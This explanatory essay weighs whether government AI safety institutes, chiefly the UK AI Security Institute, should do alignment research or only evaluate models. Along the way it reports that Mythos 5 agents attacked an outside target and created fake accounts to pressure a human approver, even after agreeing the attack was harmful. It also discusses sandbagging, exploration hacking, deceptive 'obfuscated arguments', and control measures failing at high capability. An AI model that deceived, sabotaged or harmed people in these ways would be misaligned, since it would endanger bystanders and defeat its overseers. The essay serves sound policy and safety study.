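# Should government AI safety institutes do alignment research or only evaluate models?

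## What the institutes are and what they must choose between

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, the month of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan set up its own in February 2024. By autumn 2024, seven jurisdictions had such a body or something close to it, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). An international network of institutes, launched in May 2024, began with ten members: the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute and signs its publications AISI. The American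 one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has gone by CAISSI since autumn 2026.

Araujo and colleagues describe the early institutes as small technical teams inside government, with a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The main exception among similar bodies is the EU's AI Office, which does regulate. The institutes differed widely in size. In 2024 the UK institute, AISI, had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. AISI now says it has more than 100 technical staff.

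Because the institutes have no regulatory powers, they cannot stop a company from releasing a model or, in most cases, make it hand one over for testing. DSIT, the British science ministry, wrote in the UK institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The UK institute sees new models because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreed to show them. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes these agreements as voluntary. Access can also lapse for reasons unrelated to the institute. In September 2026 the White House asked the developers to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies had finished their own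 reviews, and access took 17 days to return (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

### Evaluation and evaluation science

Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do, how it behaves and how well its protections hold. All the early institutes planned to do it in some form.

In April 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, on a simulated attack named The Last Ones. The attack takes over a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute's staff estimate that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. They ran the model ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It completed the attack in three runs and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged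 16 steps.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model can, unaided, attack at least small and weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access. The staff could not say whether it could attack a well-defended network, because their simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. Its success rate is also uncertain, since it succeeded in three of only ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%.

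Evaluators learn even less from failures. The same model could not finish a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A success proves that a model can do something under the test conditions, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask.

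Tests also go out of date quickly. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten a harder simulation with stronger defences and no deliberately planted weakness. A run succeeded only if the model recovered the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*; the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026).

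The caveats on that result matter as much as the score. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so they measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get out of them. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the intrusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advised on the simulation, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

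Evaluators also test what models tend to do without being told to. In August 2026 the UK institute caught agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitting malicious code to an outside target during a test, then creating fake accounts to press a human into approving it. To find out why, staff gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would do harm. They also edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model kept attacking at the same rate, The Indian Express reported, sometimes after agreeing that the attack would be harmful.

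Evaluation science is research on making such tests valid and reliable. It is needed partly because long tests are expensive, so evaluators have few runs to reason from, as in the three-in-ten result above. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* includes statistical methods for that situation, as well as attempts to predict a new model's abilities before anyone has tested it. Another strand is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, since a tester who does this badly will underestimate the model. The agenda also covers sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, perhaps because it has recognised the test. Solving any of these problems improves the measurement but does not make the model itself safer.

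### Alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on showing that they do. The Mythos 5 experiment exposed a fault in a model's behavior. Finding a way to train models without that fault would be alignment research.

One project on the UK institute's agenda aims for models that do not deceive. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This stops working when answers are too complicated for people to check, because a model can then earn its reward with an answer that only looks right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, whom the UK institute later recruited, and his colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI systems argue before a human judge about the answer to a question, and each may point out flaws in the other's case. The judge picks a winner, which gets the reward, and the process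 is repeated many times during training. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the strategy that wins most often.

The institute's researchers want to show that a model is honest, and their argument has two parts. The first is what AISI calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that if training has converged, some claim about the model holds, in this case that it is honest. In a debate, training has converged, roughly, when neither side could do better by changing its strategy. The second part is evidence that training on real models does converge, which the proof assumes.

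Either can fail in several ways. A dishonest debater can write an "obfuscated argument", which is quick to produce but so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. A model that never tries the honest strategy in training will not learn that this strategy wins. Human judges make systematic errors. Further training after release is meant to keep the model honest as circumstances change, but it works only on average. The model may still give an occasional dishonest answer, which is a problem where one such answer could do serious damage.

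Researchers could test debate on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They would train one model with debate and another without it, then compare how often each leads the judge to the truth and how often each lies on questions unlike those in its training. AISI says experiments still need to settle whether debate measurably improves performance, whether training reliably reaches a stable point, and whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice as the theory predicts. Good results would still leave doubt, because a model that recognised the experiment might be honest only while it lasted, so the institute's researchers want the proof as well as the experiments.

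Evaluation and alignment research produce different things. The Last Ones produced a measurement of an existing model, which the institute could publish within weeks of the model's announcement. The debate project may produce a method for training future models, or it may produce nothing, and developers would have to choose to use any method it produced.

### Safeguards research and safety cases

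Two other kinds of work sit close to these.

Safeguards research is research on protections that stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering what goes in and out. The UK institute's staff have attacked early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters of this sort. They have also published AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks, and found that leading models would carry out many of them without any trickery on the user's part. Attacking a filter to see whether it holds is evaluation; designing one that holds better is where safeguards research goes further. It differs from alignment research in where the danger comes from. A model that faithfully does what its user intends is exactly what a criminal wants, so a model can be well aligned with its user and still need safeguards. Conversely, a filter against criminals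 does little about a model that deceives an honest user. (A related line of work, called control, starts from the assumption that alignment may have failed, and tries to limit the damage by monitoring the model and restricting what it can reach.)

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write it step by step so that others can attack each step. The UK institute has sketched one arguing that an imaginary AI agent working inside an AI company would not leak sensitive information. It rests on three claims: that the testers playing the attacker got the agent to show its full ability to steal data, that the protections work at least as well in real use as in testing, and that the company estimated the risk cautiously from the test results.

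An evaluation can supply evidence for the first of those claims, and safeguards or control research can improve the protections in the second, but neither is the whole argument. In the founding paper, DSIT ruled out using the institute's evaluations to designate any system "safe". A safety case, however, is an argument that one system is safe in one setting. Researchers also use unfinished safety cases to decide what to work on, since a step without evidence is a research problem. Several of the open questions about debate came from sketches like this.

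### Four courses

An institute's narrowest option is to only test models. Japan's institute had chosen something close to this by 2024. It had announced that it would do no research and development, and it planned to adopt tests and findings from its partners abroad.

An institute can also do evaluation science, which means improving the tests as well as running them. It can fund alignment research through grants to universities, non-profit groups or companies, or have its own staff do the research. The UK institute does all of these, and its founding paper provided for safety research alongside testing.

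The demands on an institute rise unevenly across these options. A grant programme needs money and a few people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. In-house alignment research needs computing power to train models and researchers whom the developers also want to hire. Some projects also need deep access, meaning access to a model beyond sending it questions, for example to its internal activations or its training process. A tester can run something like The Last Ones without any of that.

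The disagreement is mostly about the last two options. Few people oppose evaluation science, since almost everyone wants tests to be reliable, and even critics of alignment work tend to want more research of other kinds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for instance, want the UK institute to deepen its research on verifying AI systems and tracing the actions of AI agents, but to avoid becoming a research funder.

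One side holds that an institute should keep to evaluation and the science behind it, because a trusted and independent measurement is what only a public body can offer, and should leave the repair of models to others. The other holds that an institute which only measures will keep finding faults that nobody knows how to mend, and that governments should therefore help to find the remedies, by paying for alignment research or by doing it. They part on these points:

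- where evaluation ends and alignment research begins, and whether anyone can draw that line in practice;
- whether institutes get enough access to models, and enough computing power, to do alignment research worth having;
- whether a body that helps to develop safety methods can still test them, and the companies that use them, impartially;
- whether public money does more good in outside researchers' hands than in an institute's own laboratory;
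- whether officials can judge other people's alignment research if none of their colleagues does any;
- what other regulators' experience with research arms of their own has to teach;
- which alignment problems, if any, suit a state better than a company or a university;
- whether research that needs many years can survive a change of government.

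## The case for keeping to evaluation

Few people have made this case in full. Its parts come from writers who were mostly arguing about something else, such as whether the US institute should survive or what the UK institute should do next. The combined argument is roughly that the public needs AI model tests that developers do not control, and that a government is well placed to run them. On this view, an institute that takes up alignment research moves scarce people away from testing and may lose its standing as a neutral judge, all to do research that others already do, usually with better access to models and more computing power.

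### What a public tester supplies

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, said in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Developers test their own models, but they choose which results to publish, and a bad result can delay a product. Mark MacCarthy argued in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), written when the US institute's future was in doubt, that companies rushing to build capable models can neglect protections. He said the government should therefore run a voluntary testing body that tells companies and the public what a model can do and how well it controls known risks. He also said Congress should make the institute permanent and that it "should be dedicated to evaluating" the newest models and their protections.

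His precedent is face recognition testing. Since 2017 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency that houses the institute, has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. It ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and racial background. Buyers can then compare products, and developers with poor rankings have a reason to improve, without NIST having to write a better algorithm itself.

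Something similar happens when the UK institute tests safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses), said his team reports what it finds to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Repairs are left to the developer, which has the model and knows how it was built. This works for faults that developers know how to repair, but it is much less reassuring about a model like Mythos 5, which sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and carried on with it.

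Developers cannot test their own models independently, but it is harder to show that only a state can. Non-profit groups were testing models before any institute existed. Araujo and colleagues doubt that these groups could have kept up with industry on their own, and think a government body has probably had an easier time negotiating access, because companies that refuse a voluntary request may face a compulsory one. A government body may also see sensitive information that other agencies would not give a private tester, which matters when the test concerns weapons.

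Dean Ball, an American policy writer who is wary of heavy AI regulation, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, he called measuring catastrophic risks "obviously a government function". He also wanted the institute to help with ordinary uses of AI. He gives the example of a hospital's technology chief who is considering buying a system to update health records. She cannot tell whether it is reliable enough, and the state regulator offers little guidance beyond telling her to do a good job. Ball proposes better tests based on the tasks people want AI to do. The institute could publish tools and guidelines for making these tests, and perhaps fund some of them.

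An institute that kept to evaluation would have plenty of work. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* criticised the UK institute's approach for failing to give proper assurance that AI systems are safe, and proposed evaluations that pay more attention to the setting in which people use a system. Developers have also objected. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but complained that the British and American bodies use different methods.

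An institute that only evaluates models can still address alignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute tests whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. This tests whether a model pursues the goals it was given, and an institute can do it without knowing how to train a better model.

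### What research would take from testing

An institute could in principle do both testing and alignment research, so none of this counts against the research unless there is some reason to think it makes the testing worse.

One possible argument for keeping to evaluation is that technical staff are limited. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November 2026, call them the UK institute's most critical asset and warn it against overstretching them. They also note that it pays less than the private sector. One could go further than they do and argue that each person working on alignment means one fewer tester. That is true only if the institute has a fixed number of posts or a fixed pool of recruits, and the same people are able and willing to do either job. For example, if 20 of 100 technical staff work on alignment, testing loses a fifth of its people, unless some of the 20 would never have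 joined to run tests.

Moving staff from testing to alignment research is harder on a small institute. If a team of twelve assigned four people to alignment, it would lose a third of its capacity to test. The UK institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, many times that of its American counterpart. Advice to keep to evaluation might therefore be right for most of the world's institutes but not for the largest.

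The other possible argument is about neutrality. In their summary, Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts, whom they do not name, worry that the institutes' closeness to industry could affect their impartiality. That worry applies to testing as much as to research. The specific argument against alignment research that follows is again a reconstruction. If an institute's staff develop a training method, a developer adopts it, and the institute then tests the resulting model, a bad result would embarrass the testers as well as the developer. Staff two years into a joint project that depends on seeing a model's internal workings would also have more to lose from publishing an unwelcome evaluation than a team that only wanted to test the next model.

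Developers grant access voluntarily, so every tester already has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The neutrality argument against research therefore holds only if research adds to that pressure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead use neutrality to argue for deeper research on highly technical questions, where they say the UK institute could act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

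### What the research would be worth

Even a small cost to testing would be too much if the research produced little, and there are two reasons to think it might.

The first argument is that a state may not be able to do alignment research well. Some alignment projects need deep access to models, and the UK has no frontier AI company of its own. Asked in October 2026 about access to the latest models, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A tester who loses access for 17 days publishes late, but a researcher halfway through a study of how a model changes during training may have to start again.

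Narayan was talking about testing, though, and so were Cavanaugh and Camilleri when they wrote that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw nearly the opposite lesson from that dependence. They want the institute to develop other kinds of work because it can no longer count on seeing models before release, and they point out that shifting away from pre-release testing would free up capacity. If access is unreliable, an institute that only tests unreleased models may be unable to do its job.

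Computing power is also an argument for both sides. An institute cannot match a frontier developer, but it is better placed than universities and non-profits. Christina Knight argued in an interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, that many independent researchers lack the computing power for robust safety work, whereas the government has money.

The remaining difficulty is that alignment research may take many years to produce results, while governments change their priorities every few years. None of the writers here uses this to argue that governments should avoid such research, so this argument is also a reconstruction. Testing bodies are vulnerable to politics too. Ball recalls that in early 2025 the new administration suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, who made up almost all of the US institute's staff. The institute kept them.

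The second reason is to avoid duplicating others' work. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that when Sunak announced the UK institute, unnamed critics said it risked repeating work that technology companies were already doing. Araujo and colleagues report a related criticism, that institutes may be redundant alongside existing organisations such as standards bodies. Both criticisms are about institutes in general, and the first would also count against the testing that this case defends.

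Critics could argue that a government institute doing alignment research would duplicate existing work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their own safety teams, and universities and non-profits work on the same problems. Britain also has a second public body in the field, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious long-range research and runs a programme called Safeguarded AI.

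Still, two groups working on one problem are not necessarily wasting money, because each can check the other's results. The charge of duplication carries weight only if the same money or people would have achieved as much elsewhere. The best evidence against that comes from the UK institute. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 30 November 2026) reported that the institute had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If so, the work already under way elsewhere has not been enough. But the institute does alignment research and so has an interest in saying this, and an unsolved problem is not proof that a state's contribution would help to solve it.

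Critics might also call it mission creep when an institute's work gradually spreads beyond its original task. None of the writers named here applies the phrase to the UK institute. Ball comes nearest with his complaint that the Biden administration stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to existential risk, which made it polarising and hard to act on. But he was defending the institute, and he wasn't objecting to alignment research. A reader who commented under his essay wanted a narrower body than Ball did, arguing that focused organisations are more likely to succeed, and would have left most industries' tests to their existing regulators. The charge is hard to make against the UK institute because DSIT put research and technical tools within its scope from the beginning. A critic would have to argue that the balance has shifted too far.

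### Which kinds of research the objections reach

Nobody quoted here objects to all research. MacCarthy comes closest to wanting an institute that only evaluates, but even he says that the science of assessing trustworthiness "is just beginning" and wants government experts to work on it with companies. His case for a narrow role also depends on his view that the danger of out-of-control AI destroying humanity is speculative and distracting, and that biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks deserve the attention instead. Anyone who takes loss of control more seriously needs another reason to accept his conclusion.

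The objections about staff, access and computing power apply mainly to in-house research. They largely do not apply to grants, since the recipients do the work and find the models and computers. Grants still involve paperwork, may duplicate other funders' work, and pose some risk to neutrality if the institute pays people whose methods or models it later tests. Araujo and colleagues credit the early institutes' speed partly to their freedom from complicated procedures, which become more important as an agency gets closer to deciding who receives public money. They do not use this as an argument against grants, but a sceptic could.

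Cavanaugh and Camilleri object to grant-making. They want the UK's AI Security Institute to concentrate on work where it adds something unique, and they give "becoming a research funder" as an example of what to avoid, along with leading the use of AI across the public sector. But the institute already funds research. In February 2026 it announced that its Alignment Project, a grant programme with outside partners, was funding 60 projects and that the programme's total funding had reached £27 million.

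Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a British industry of firms that test AI systems. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could become the standard tool, and its staff could help set the requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would then certify the firms that meet those requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this goes beyond the institute's present remit and would need a political decision.

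They favour research on verification and AI agents, organised as one or more "big bets". The institute would run it with ARIA, advising on priorities and lending its technical teams. So they object to the institute acting as a funder, but not to state-backed research.

The argument for keeping an institute to evaluation has to show that public testing is valuable, which hardly anyone disputes, and that research would harm that testing through lost staff or lost trust. Whether it has to show more depends on how large the harm is. If doing alignment research made people stop believing an institute's test results, that would be reason enough to keep it out of the institute, however good the research was. The government could still pay for the work through another body, such as ARIA. If the institute would lose only a few testers, the argument also has to show that those people would do more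 good testing, which depends heavily on whether alignment research duplicates other work or suffers from poor access.

The case for keeping to evaluation would lose little without the claim that only a state can test independently. It would also lose little without the charge of mission creep, since a government can change a remit that no longer suits it. The case is weaker against institutes giving grants for alignment research, because grants take few testers away from evaluation and require little access to models. There, the case depends mostly on whether funding research compromises an institute as a tester and whether other funders would have paid for the same work.

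## The case for doing alignment research

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team explained its plans and the reasons for them in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*. The team works on the risk that AI systems act on their own, outside human control, and do very serious harm. It believes no known technical remedy for this risk is reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If so, a government that only tests models will eventually find a danger that nobody knows how to remove.

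The institute also works on safeguards and control, but *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* gives its reasons for thinking these will not be enough. Safeguards against misuse were not designed to withstand a misaligned model that tries to get around them. Control measures allow for such a model, but the institute thinks they become unreliable above some level of capability, because the model's behavior becomes too hard for people to audit. Beyond that level, safety would depend on what the model is trying to do.

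The institute does not say how capable a model would have to be for control to fail. A sceptic could accept the whole argument and reply that control may hold for years, which might be long enough for companies or universities to solve alignment. That depends on how fast models improve. The institute says the gap between capabilities and protections is "growing fast", and its latest cyber results support the part about capabilities. OpenAI's models solved Zero Energy, a simulation that staff had spent five months building, the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The models ran without safeguards, so the test provides little evidence about protections.

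### From a claim to a research question

The team's plan is partly a response to poor coordination among researchers. The most useful alignment problem to work on depends on what everyone else is doing, which researchers often cannot see. They drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that matter more. The team therefore takes a proposed method, sketches the safety case a developer would need to rely on it, and looks for steps with no evidence behind them. It tries to restate each gap as a problem that a specialist could solve without following the rest of the argument. Then it looks for and funds people with the right skills who do not yet work on alignment, such as complexity theorists.

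Its first sketch is for debate, the training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A developer relying on debate would have to defend four claims:

- training has in fact taught the models to play the game well;
- the game rewards correct answers, provided the models play it well;
- the model will behave in much the same way after release;
- it is enough for safety that the model is correct most of the time.

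The first claim could fail if a model never tries the honest strategy in training. A model that avoids strategies on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking, can appear to have learned all it can. Existing theory can predict when training will come close to the best possible result, but only under mathematical conditions that neural networks do not meet.

One proposal for studying that gap is to take two trained debaters, freeze one, and keep training the other to beat it. If the frozen debater already played about as well as possible, its opponent should gain little. A sharp fall in the frozen debater's score would suggest that it had missed something, whether or not it was holding back. A steady score would be weaker evidence, because the opponent is also a model and might be avoiding good strategies too. A machine-learning researcher could run this experiment on an existing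 model without having a view on whether debate will solve alignment.

The fourth claim concerns the problem of rare errors. The proofs the team hopes for would usually guarantee a small error rate rather than none, and a model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers will be wrong about 1,000 times in a million. If these errors were scattered at random, as standard theory assumes, a user could guard against many of them by combining several answers. But a sufficiently advanced model might control where its errors fall and put them where a lie would do the most damage. Researchers would then need to find the inputs on which a model would misbehave, which the team calls "eliciting bad contexts". This also gives people who study the inner workings of neural networks a narrower task, because they would need to find those inputs but not decipher the whole network.

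The team wrote that it was a long way from being able to produce a safety case of this kind. It also wrote that theory predicted debate would not even approximately produce honesty until somebody dealt with obfuscated arguments, which are convoluted false arguments that take far longer to refute than to write. One reader who commented under the agenda did not expect debate to work at all, but thought solving many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. This counts in the plan's favour, because not all the money would be wasted if debate failed. But the pieces may still never add up to a method that developers can use.

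### Why companies may do too little

Developers have commercial reasons to work on alignment. Customers want models that follow instructions, and an agent that attacks strangers would hurt its developer's business. The economic case for public money is that developers' commercial gain from alignment research is smaller than its value to everyone. This case is a reconstruction from the ordinary economics of public goods, which many people can use at once and which are hard to withhold from those who did not pay.

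Suppose a piece of research costs £10 million and would save each of five developers £4 million. It is worth £20 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone. They could share the cost, though each would save money by letting the others pay and using the published result. A developer that did pay might keep the method secret, leaving its rivals' models as unsafe as before. The £20 million also excludes the benefit to people outside the industry whom a misaligned model could harm.

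The argument is stronger for some alignment research than for the rest. A company gains directly from making its current product more reliable, but much less from proving that a popular training method will break down on far more capable models, or from theory that its competitors can use just as easily. The work on debate is mostly of the latter kind.

The evidence that companies underinvest is suggestive at best. Twenty-five prominent scientists warned that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). But that figure counts papers rather than money, companies do not publish all their work, and nobody knows what the right share would be. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence",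 as reported in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, so his remark may reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than a lack of investment.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That is a real sacrifice in a competitive industry. But a company can take great care over its own model and still underfund research that would mainly help others.

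Even if companies do too little, a safety institute need not make up the difference. A government could fund universities or a research funder such as ARIA instead. It could also make the companies pay. The 25 scientists wanted governments to require developers to show, using safety cases, that their systems cannot cause harm. This would give developers a reason to fund the research those cases needed.

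The alignment team answers that somebody has to work out which problems matter and divide them up. That is useful, but it doesn't require a government body. A university group could do it too, and since the team publishes its list of open problems, anyone with money can already fund work on them.

A better reason to have institutes do this research is that their staff test new models. People who have seen Mythos 5 write that an attack would be harmful and then continue with it probably know better which alignment problems already exist. They can also test proposed fixes on the problems they found. This advantage shrinks when a developer withholds a model, and a good published report would give outsiders some of the same knowledge.

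Much of the team's plan is to pay other people, so it makes a stronger case for a funder with a few expert staff than for a large government laboratory. But the team also plans to run its own experiments to check whether the theory applies to real models.

### What a body that sells no models can add

A developer that says its training method makes models honest has an interest in being believed. A government institute sells no models, so its assessment of the method may carry more weight.

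A government institute would be well suited to run one of the experiments in the alignment team's agenda. A "red team" trains a model to have bad goals, using any data and methods within a limit on computing power. A second group, which does not know what the red team did, then applies the alignment method being tested. The method succeeds to the extent that it removes the bad behavior. If a developer ran this experiment itself, outsiders would have to trust that it had chosen a capable red team and would have published a failure.

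Still, plenty of other bodies sell no rival models. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, none of them part of a government. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors get access to some of OpenAI's internal resources, including partly trained models and training data, and their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme, though he says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Assessors on these terms depend on the company's permission, but so does the UK institute.

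The credibility argument is also stronger for checking alignment methods than for inventing them. An institute that spent five years developing a version of debate would have a stake in its success. If credibility is what a state contributes, its researchers might do best to focus on finding which of other people's methods fail.

### Measurement and rules

Supporters of alignment research also argue that measuring a danger does not reduce it. Testing also has limits as a way to measure danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish the most a model can do, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. It concludes that evaluations are valuable but should not be the main way to ensure that AI is safe.

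Sceptics reply that measurement reduces danger when somebody acts on it. A bad test result can persuade a developer to delay a release, a bank to repair its network or a minister to change the law, and none of these requires a solution to alignment. This is a good argument when people can avoid the danger by holding a model back or strengthening their defences. It is less convincing if companies will keep building more capable models whatever the test results, because then somebody has to know how to make those models safe.

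Governments may also need the results of alignment research before they can write sensible rules. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that the main risks are speculative and poorly understood, so early regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting could mean tolerating a great deal of risk. As a partial solution, he proposes investing heavily in research on the risks and ways to mitigate them.

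A law can't require developers to use a reliable alignment method if nobody has one. It could require them to write a safety case instead, but officials would then have to judge whether its argument about, say, exploration hacking was sound.

Karnofsky thinks a mature understanding could easily take decades, so he wants companies to adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them as they learn, with governments encouraging the process. His article does not settle who should do the research, but alignment research inside an institute might improve those revisions. Governments will still have to make many of their decisions before that research has produced much.

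### The letter to the prime minister

Eighteen months after the alignment team published its agenda, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a similar warning to Andy Burnham. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November and published by the government the next day, said that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also said that those techniques "have significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported. The directors believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain".

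They were concerned that AI is taking over the work of building AI. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the letter reported that Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, compared with about half a day at the start of the year. Once models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other models. Mistakes those models miss could then affect the next generation of models.

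This strengthens the argument for the alignment team's work on honesty. The team had argued in 2025 that honest AI systems could help with the rest of alignment research without the risk of sabotage. It added that honesty would not be enough, since an honest researcher can still be wrong.

The directors acknowledged in the letter that shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also noted that many of the figures were the developers' own estimates. Their admission of uncertainty makes the letter read less like a bid for money.

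Neither The Straits Times nor Inc. Russia reports that the letter asked for more alignment research or more testing. Inc. Russia does report that the institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards for industry within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. The letter also complained that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. Inspection might solve that, but better alignment methods would not.

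The letter is therefore good evidence of what the institute believes about the state of the science, but it does not show which kind of work the institute should do. The government's response leaned towards evaluation. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and promised details of new international standards. The first of his four "guardrails" was that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to step in when it goes wrong, which is close to the aim of alignment research. But the new money listed in the press release, £500 million from the Budget, is for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

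## How the UK institute came to do alignment and safeguards research

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in funding. The Taskforce was to research and test the safety of advanced AI, find uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. He later told The New York Times that the speed of AI progress had surprised even them.

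The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. That day, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the change would give the Taskforce a more permanent structure (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The institute took over only the Taskforce's safety work, and Donelan's department, DSIT, kept the other two jobs.

### What the founding paper allowed

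DSIT published the founding paper the same day and gave the institute three core functions. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, "drive foundational AI safety research", and help governments, companies, researchers and the public to exchange information. DSIT updated the paper's web page in January 2024, but the change log mentions only an added page, so there is no sign that DSIT added the research function later.

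DSIT justified including research by writing that evaluations alone could not ensure that advanced AI was safe, partly because there might be fundamental limits to what they can reveal. Supporters of alignment research now give a similar reason.

DSIT's examples of possible research included building tools for governing AI, such as secure ways to train a model further on sensitive data, and improving the science of evaluation. The institute could also look for "novel approaches to safer AI systems", focusing on promising ideas that other people were neglecting. DSIT's examples of these were modest, and included studying what happens when developers train models on data that other models produced, and finding ways to stop personalised assistants from trapping people in filter bubbles. Few readers of that list would have predicted a team trying to prove that superintelligent models are honest,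 but DSIT's wording did not exclude one.

DSIT also expected the people who tested safeguards to research possible fixes, so the founding paper covered safeguards research under both evaluation and research.

### A first year spent mostly on tests

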